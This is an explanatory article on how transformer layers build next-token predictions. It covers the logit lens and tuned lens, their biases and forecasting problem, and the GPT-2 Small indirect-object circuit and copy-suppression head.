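# What different transformer layers do, and whether the upper layers mainly sharpen predictions formed earlier

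## How a transformer builds a prediction, and what sharpening means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. The layers have similar structures, but each has its own learned weights. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output alone. But earlier layers' outputs have the same shape, and since 2020 researchers have been decoding them into predictions too. These often match the model's final prediction well before the last layer.

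A common view is that the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly make the model surer of it. In the strong version given by *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), early layers determine the final prediction and later ones mostly pass it along. This version is based on earlier observations that the internal state often barely changes in the last layers. Testing it requires a careful definition of what it means for a layer to change a prediction.

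### One token's path through the model

A good model continues the prompt "Rome is in" with "Italy". The model first looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector at the position of "in" represents the word "in" and contains nothing about Rome.

This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head moves information between positions: it gives the present token and every earlier one a weight, mixes their transformed vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. That is how anything about Rome can reach the last position. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position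 at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and each neuron's value sets how much of one fixed vector, its output weights, goes into the stream. If F stands for everything a layer adds, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

and the state after the last layer is the original embedding plus the sum of all the layers' additions. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still uses this description.

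After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into one score per token, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between logits therefore matter, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

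The plus sign in the update is what makes it possible to decode a middle layer at all. In older deep networks each layer replaced its input with something new, so a classifier built for the last layer had no reason to work on an earlier one. In a transformer, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits in terms of any middle state:

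logits = Unembed( Norm( h(l) + everything the later layers add ) )

Without the later layers' additions, the residual stream is still a vector of the same size in the same space, so the model's own normalisation and unembedding can turn it into a next-token distribution, called an *intermediate prediction*. This simplest form of decoding is the logit lens. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream as a path through the embedding space, where each layer's output is a step and each point has a token distribution.

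Before its first layer, a transformer has little to base a prediction on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given "Rome is in", it would have to guess the next token from "in" alone.

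Addition makes it possible to decode a middle layer's state, but the result may not be meaningful. Training fits the unembedding to final-layer vectors, and nothing requires a middle layer to write in a form that the unembedding can use. Elhage and colleagues also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A middle state can therefore contain a lot of information that doesn't appear in the decoded prediction. Each term F(h(l)) in the sum also depends on everything the earlier layers wrote, so removing one layer's addition changes the additions after it.

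### Four things a late layer could do

Three measures describe how a prediction changes from one layer to the next. *Entropy*, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when every token in GPT-2's vocabulary is equally likely. *KL divergence*, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far distribution p is from distribution q. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which two distributions have the same most probable token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used all three in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* to compare intact models with damaged ones.

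Suppose a middle layer's intermediate prediction assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to tokens A, B and C. The table shows how a later layer could change these logits, and the KL divergence of each new distribution from the old one.

| Effect of the later layer | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0 | A |
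| Sharpening (logits doubled) | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.12 | A |
| Flattening (logits halved) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.07 | A |
| Re-ranking (top two swapped) | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.42 | B |

*Sharpening* concentrates probability on the tokens that already rank highest, without changing their order. *Flattening* spreads probability more evenly, also without changing the order. *Re-ranking* changes which token comes first. Doubling the logits doesn't affect a user who always takes the most probable token, but it does affect one who samples, because B now comes up half as often.

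No single measure distinguishes these three changes. Entropy stays the same under the swap, and top-1 agreement stays the same under sharpening and flattening. KL divergence changes in all three cases but doesn't show which one occurred, so a steady fall in KL divergence between the intermediate and final predictions is not evidence that the layers are sharpening. Real layers can also make several of these changes at once.

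A late layer might also compute something for later tokens to use without changing the present prediction. Attention heads at later positions read the stream at this one, and Elhage and colleagues think that part of the stream's space is often reserved for tokens other than the present one. Lad and colleagues also describe middle layers as building features for the next token or for future ones. This computation may not affect the intermediate prediction at its own position, so the layer may appear to do nothing there. The last layer is an exception because no attention head comes after it, so its output goes only to the unembedding.

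### Why a longer vector does not sharpen

Doubling the logits sharpens, and the unembedding is just a matrix multiplication. It would seem that a layer could sharpen by doubling the length of the residual stream. The final normalisation prevents this. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h) = gain × h / √(mean of h²)

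Doubling h also doubles the divisor. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, proves that rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gain. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, but uniform scaling still cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor.

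This matters because the stream gets longer with depth. Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements on several models in which its length grows exponentially, but that growth alone doesn't raise confidence. To sharpen a prediction, a layer has to change the vector's direction. Suppose the final vector has a part of length 3 in directions the unembedding responds to and a part of length 4, at right angles, in directions it ignores. The total length is 5, so, leaving aside the gain and offset, normalisation gives the useful part three fifths of the standard length. If a layer cancels the ignored part, the useful part gets the full standard length, which multiplies every logit by 5/3. If a layer adds to the ignored part, every logit shrinks. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that "entropy neurons" in the final layers of several models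 work this way.

Because of the same geometry, late layers can matter even though they barely change the residual stream. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a small addition in the right direction is enough to swap their order.

### Testing what a component does

Decoding a prediction is only observation, so researchers intervene to find out whether a component matters to the output. *Ablation* removes a component's output to see how the prediction changes. The crudest method replaces the output with zeros, but later layers may depend on its average value as a constant offset, in which case zeroing does damage that has nothing to do with the prompt. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the output with its average over a dataset.

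*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, replacing one MLP's output during "Rome is in" with its output during "Paris is in" changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Denoising copies a state from a working prompt into a corrupted one and shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into the working prompt and shows what is necessary for the behaviour. If two heads do the same job, either one may be sufficient and neither necessary. Results can also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and scores the outcome, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

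*Direct logit attribution* takes much less computation. It multiplies a component's output by a token's column of the unembedding, which gives how much the component adds to that token's logit. This would be exact if the logits were a plain sum of contributions, but the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the total, and the method treats that number as fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the estimate for every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in logits when they subtracted the head's output before normalising. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero. Even an exact figure would leave out a component's effects through later layers.

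### Refinement and circuits

One view of depth, *iterative inference*, is older than today's language models. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) used it to explain a puzzling result in image classifiers. Removing any layer from a conventional 15-layer network raised its error on a ten-way test to about 90%, which is chance level, while removing almost any layer from a network with additive updates did little harm. The paper proposed that neighbouring layers in networks with additive updates refine estimates of the same features instead of each computing new ones.

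Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this a mathematical form. If each layer's addition is small, the final loss (the error that training reduces) is roughly

loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(i)) + Σ F(h(j)) · ∂loss/∂h(j)

with the sum running over the layers from i upwards. Each term multiplies what a layer adds by the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore pushes every layer to write against the gradient, a small step downhill. In their image networks the higher layers behaved like this most clearly. In two of the four designs, the first few layers changed the state drastically, and the researchers took those layers to be building new features.

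They also looked at borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. The next layer up corrected a significant share of them. So refinement differs from sharpening, because a layer that slightly improves a guess will re-rank the candidates whenever the top two are close.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would produce in a space with 8.4 million dimensions, but it still leaves most of each addition at right angles to the gradient. To a first approximation, a layer passes the test if removing it would raise the loss, whether or not it is specialised, so the test provides little evidence about how the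 work is divided among layers.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes each layer's input as a guess at the final output, and the layer as reducing the error in that guess. On this account, several attention heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it and probably leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing, so a later head can do the job instead.

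The other picture is the circuit hypothesis, which holds that small sets of components at particular depths carry out particular tasks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of this hypothesis in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The tests check whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary components. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand matched the hypothesis, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

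*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, calls the two hypotheses "non-competing", and a model could well use circuits for some steps and refinement for others. But the hypotheses lead to different expectations. If overlapping layers refine a shared guess, intermediate predictions should improve gradually, and removing one layer should do little damage. If a circuit produces the answer, the answer should appear abruptly at the depth where the circuit writes it, and removing the right few heads should break that task but not others. Under either hypothesis, the upper layers might only sharpen the prediction, provided that refinement has already settled the order of the candidate answers or that no circuit affecting the answer sits in those layers.

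## Reading GPT-2's layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried decoding GPT-2's middle layers with the model's own final readout, and found that the results often made sense. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, named the method the logit lens. For layer l it computes

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax( Unembed( Norm( h(l) ) ) )

The logit lens takes the earlier formula for the final logits, sets all the later layers' additions to zero, and applies the softmax. At the last layer there are no later additions, so the lens gives the model's actual output. A paper on BERT, a slightly older language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before the blog post, but most later work builds on the post.

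### Guesses that converge

Most of the post's examples come from the 48-layer GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers. nostalgebraist fed it the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top guess at every position for every second layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some positions skipped a stage. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was first "oreceptor" (an autoreceptor is a kind of receptor on nerve cells), and higher layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the abstract continues with "billion", the guess was "million" and later a comma.

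By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. nostalgebraist described the rest of the network as refining a "pretty good guess". In both examples, though, this refinement changes which token ranks first.

One example in the post that introduced the logit lens fits poorly with the idea of gradual refinement. The prompt mentions that "when people say plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then begins a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma". At the first "plasma", the lens ranked that token unusually high from layer to layer. At the second "say", "plasma" ranked low through nearly all the layers and reached first place only in the last few. In another prompt, which repeated the same text several times, the upper half of the network picked up the pattern, but the lower half still hadn't after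 several repetitions. So some of GPT-2's answers came from the upper layers.

### The missing input token

The input token disappeared quickly, and this puzzled nostalgebraist most. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the lens assigns nearly all the probability to the input token. After one layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. It changed smoothly from there.

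The post attributes the smoothness to two things. Each layer adds to the stream, so by default the vector stays in the same coordinates. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors many small changes over one big one. Ten changes of size 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one change of size 1. But this ought to make the input fade gradually too. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to look mostly like the input and the late ones mostly like the output, with a gradual change in the middle.

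Two readers suggested that part of the puzzle came from the measurement, because the plots showed KL divergence only from the final output. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, far from the top but well above the middle of the vocabulary. Nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens such as "plasma" so that later layers can copy them. But "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract faded at their first appearance, which doesn't fit this explanation. Another reader thought the jump was natural, because an embedding depends on one word while the first layer can draw on hundreds.

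Whatever the explanation, the token must have stayed in the residual stream, because the model eventually copied "plasma", but it was in a part that the unembedding doesn't respond to. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what the vectors contain.

### Models on which the logit lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and got little out of GPT-Neo, an open family of GPT-style models. Keeping the network's last layer in the readout helped somewhat:

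Unembed( Norm( h(l) + F_last(h(l)) ) )

Even so, Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable before layer 21 when they used this version on GPT-Neo 2.7B. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the plain logit lens ranked the *input* token first in more than half the layers. The quick disappearance of the input seen in GPT-2 therefore doesn't happen in all transformers.

The lens also had a systematic bias. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo 2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias makes it hard to treat the intermediate predictions as a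 model revising its prediction in response to evidence. If the lens at some layer always gives certain tokens too little probability, an observer can predict that later layers will raise it, whatever the prompt.

### How coordinates drift between layers

The 2020 post had already described how the logit lens could fail on a model that works well. Suppose each layer rotates the vector it receives, then does its usual work in the rotated coordinates. The rotation loses no information, and the network can still compute exactly what it did before. But if a middle layer stores the difference between "Italy" and "France" along one axis and the unembedding responds to another, the logit lens won't show that difference unless the vector is first rotated to match the unembedding.

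Belrose and colleagues found evidence of a milder version of this. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of entries in the vector varies together. If two layers store information in the same way, their matrices should be similar. The similarity fell steadily as the layers got further apart, though two outlier dimensions, which first appear at layer 4, hid this until the researchers removed them. The covariance of the final layer, whose coordinates the unembedding is trained to use, often differed sharply from that of the layers before it.

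The logit lens also shares a problem with zero ablation. If the later layers add vectors whose average is far from zero, every intermediate vector is missing a constant that the unembedding normally receives.

### Deriving the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems. Write R for the sum of the later layers' additions, which the logit lens sets to zero. The first correction sets R to a learned constant b(l) instead. The second multiplies h(l) by a learned matrix A(l), which can rotate and stretch the vector into the final layer's coordinates:

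TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A(l) h(l) + b(l) )

Belrose and colleagues call each pair of matrix and offset a translator. They start A(l) as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, freeze the model itself, and choose A(l) and b(l) to minimise the average of

KL( final output ‖ TunedLens(h(l)) )

Each translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, because training on the true next word could teach it facts about text that the model hasn't learned. For GPT-2 Small, a translator needs a matrix of about 590,000 numbers, while a new unembedding would need 38.6 million. Training ran for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

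### Tests of the tuned lens

The main test was perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the real next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on all of them, and it generally improved with each successive layer. It was also much less biased. The GPT-Neo result is harder to interpret because the researchers kept the last transformer layer in the lens, so the readout includes computation that hasn't yet happened at the middle layer. On BLOOM, they tested with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens did better than the logit lens both times.

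A translator trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, and the loss grew as the layers' covariances became less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is good evidence for the drift explanation, because if each translator had just learned something peculiar to its own layer, there would be no reason for the loss to grow as the covariances diverged.

To measure when a prediction settles, Belrose and colleagues defined an example's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Later layers can change only the probabilities or the order of lower-ranked tokens. One would expect harder examples to settle later. They measured difficulty by how long Pythia 12B had to train before its answer to an example stopped changing. Prediction depth from the tuned lens correlated better with this measure than depth from the logit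 lens on 8 of 11 multiple-choice tasks. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens, so harder examples appeared to settle earlier under the logit lens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that both lenses only observe the model. To test whether the model relies on the same features as the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed them from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values of the ten most influential directions with those from a different prompt. The resulting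 shifts in the lens's prediction and the model's output were more closely aligned at later layers, and somewhat more closely aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### Decoding a layer or forecasting the output

These tests leave open a different worry. The translator learns to match the final output, so it has every incentive to anticipate what the later layers will do. Some algebra makes this concrete. The final state is h(l) + R. If the translator were fitted by squared error, the best one would be exactly

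A(l) h(l) + b(l) = h(l) + (the part of R that a linear function of h(l) can predict)

Fitting the translator by KL divergence still rewards it for predicting the results of later layers. The translator is supposed to learn only a change of coordinates, but it can also learn any later computation whose result a linear function can predict. Suppose a middle layer represents "Mars" and a later layer nearly always turns that into "red". The translator can learn that step itself, and the lens will then show "red" at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed it.

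Neither causal test would detect this, because removing the Mars direction would change the lens's "red" and the model's "red" in the same way.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Llama 2 passes through English words on its way to an answer in another language. They rejected the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final non-English answer would, they wrote, "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

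The clearest example comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the two lenses on this model with the paper's own Jacobian lens. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while "Mars" appeared only in some layers and at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think that early signals indicate what kind of token the answer will be, and that the tuned lens then gives the most likely token of that kind. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those concepts than the logit lens. It recovered almost none in the two sets where the next token was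 a full stop or a line break.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its offset. Its matrix was effectively the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the two lenses gave almost the same predictions. The offset is the same for every prompt, so the better fit in those layers doesn't show what the model has done with a particular prompt.

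*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, attributes the failure to correlation. A model that represents basketball in its middle layers will probably represent certain related concepts by the final layers, and regression picks up those concepts too.

In one case, however, the tuned lens seems to have uncovered an intermediate result rather than hidden one. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small transformer goes from "best" to "worst" in the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* by decoding what individual components write to the residual stream. With the logit lens, the relevant components were readable only in layers 9 to 11, the last three. With the tuned lens, they appeared about six layers earlier. Some of this could be the lens forecasting the final answer, "worst", which a component in layer 3 already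 seemed to promote. But a component in layer 5 decoded to "opposite", a plausible step toward that answer.

The logit lens is safer for finding intermediate steps, provided that the layer's coordinates are close enough to the final layer's. It is not trained to match the model's output, so when "Mars" appears in its readout, that cannot be a result of training the lens. The tuned lens is better for measuring how early the final prediction can be recovered, and it may be the only one of the two that works on models like BLOOM.

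The logit lens and the tuned lens can mislead in opposite directions about what the upper layers do. The logit lens can show an answer too late if earlier layers already represent it in different coordinates. The upper layers then appear to compute the answer when they are only converting it into the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it, which makes the upper layers appear only to sharpen it. The tuned lens's smooth convergence is weak evidence for the sharpening view because its training objective pushes every layer's readout towards the final distribution.

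### The logit lens on recent models

The logit lens still works well on GPT-2. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026) reports that it beat the best-tuned Jacobian lens on that model by a factor of roughly 100 in median rank. Researchers still use the logit lens widely on newer models, but many trust only its readouts from the upper layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to label news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than either letter, so a confident readout there didn't reflect confidence about whether the news was real.

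How early the lens starts to work varies even between models of the same kind. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured its accuracy on two models that take speech as input. On Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21. On Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and rose sharply at layer 21. The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, got nearly the same results when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, although this was a small check with a single random seed.

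In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) examined what a layer might still contain when the logit lens can't decode an answer from it. Nadaf tested versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. For each task, Nadaf took the average difference between the model's internal states with and without worked examples, and added this "function vector" to the residual stream. Adding the vector worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could decode answers only in layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model successfully even though no layer had the right token in the lens's top ten more than 10% of the time.

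The comparison somewhat favors steering, which usually counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to show it as the very next token. Nadaf also tried a cut-down tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. This lens had a diagonal matrix, though, so it could rescale each entry of the vector but not rotate the vector, and rotation is a large part of what a full translator is for. A small neural network trained to find the answers did better and recovered them in 5 of the 10 cases. In those 5 cases, at least, the information was present in a form that the logit lens couldn't show.

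In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens as a baseline on 18 language models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, OLMo 3 and gpt-oss-20B. They left out the tuned lens because of the forecasting problem. Their method runs a vector from a middle layer through the remaining layers while blocking information from other token positions. On most of the models, this recovered more of the known concepts than the logit lens did, and generally at earlier layers. But the later MLPs still run, so they may derive some of those concepts from the vector. To limit this, the method reduces the contributions of roughly the last fifth of the layers, where the stream shifts towards the next token.

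## The circuit that completes a sentence with the right name

The logit lens and the tuned lens show when a prediction appears, but not which components produced it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces most of that process for one simple task in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The paper identifies 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer, and half of them are in the last three layers.

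A model can solve the task by discarding the name that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and most later work on the circuit measures success by this logit difference.

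### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues searched for the heads by starting at the logits and working backwards, using a variant of activation patching called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or heads they had already found. All other attention heads kept their original outputs, so no effect could pass through them.

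The table lists the seven classes of head. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so GPT-2 Small's last layer is layer 11.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | where "John" appeared before |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
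| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" | where "John" appeared before |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | more support for "Mary" if the name movers fail |

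The lowest heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous-token head first marks "went" as the word after "John", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went" because of that mark. Induction heads normally help a model continue repeated text by predicting that the word that followed "John" before will follow it again. Here their output seems to serve as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

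All this information is still at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads (S is the repeated subject) move it to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the queries match "John" less well.

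Two signals do this. A token signal identifies the name "John", and a position signal identifies the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by copying in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences where only one of the signals was different. The results roughly fitted a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and a token signal from an unrelated name counts as 0. With both signals inverted, GPT-2 scored "John" 3.16 higher than "Mary", a margin nearly as large as the one "Mary" had before.

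So the choice between the two names depends on information already in place after layer 8. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) supports this. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest set of heads to pass the paper's sufficiency threshold of 0.9 consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads, and no pair scored above 0.466. In five models of the same size, trained identically except for the random seed, two or three heads were enough even at a threshold of 0.95.

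But this information is about which name to avoid and doesn't yet favour "Mary" in the logits. The name movers do that by giving "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copying it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's output weights and the unembedding. For the name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

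Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large direct effect on the logit difference. A logit lens applied after layer 8 should therefore show little preference for "Mary", unless the MLPs supply one. If it does show little preference, the name movers are putting "Mary" ahead of "John" for the first time, not sharpening an earlier prediction. They do this by turning a decision that the lens can't show into a prediction of a token.

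### How complete the circuit is

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The circuit passed this test of faithfulness but did less well on completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should lower performance by the same amount. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways to find the name. The circuit also doesn't account for the MLPs.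 Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

Later work has raised further doubts about the 87% figure and the three-step rule. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score is highly sensitive to the ablation method. For example, the published circuit is a set of connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by removing whole heads. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that the rule shouldn't be able to solve. The circuit kept a high logit difference, even where the full model's performance dropped, and most of its heads behaved almost as they had on the original prompts. The rule therefore doesn't fully describe what the heads compute, though the heads themselves seem to be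 the right ones.

Patching can also mislead. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect patching measures for one component includes its interactions with others. In this circuit, components whose importance depends on the state of others can look irrelevant or more important than they are. The link from S-inhibition heads to name movers holds up better. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tested it directly and found that, with the name mover's output fixed, the measured effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

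### Copy suppression

L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this is a hedge, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", a model that copies too readily would predict "love" again. The head counteracts this in three steps:

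1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", so the residual stream at "and" already points towards that token.
2. L10H7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". The correct word, "war", gains probability as a result.

The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token's unembedding vector and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. In 84.70% of cases, the token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

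They then measured how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression. They kept the head's attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next tokens. From its output, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

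effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the direct effect removed)

The average over the web text was 76.9%. The remainder includes anything else the head does. McDougall and colleagues couldn't say precisely when or how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

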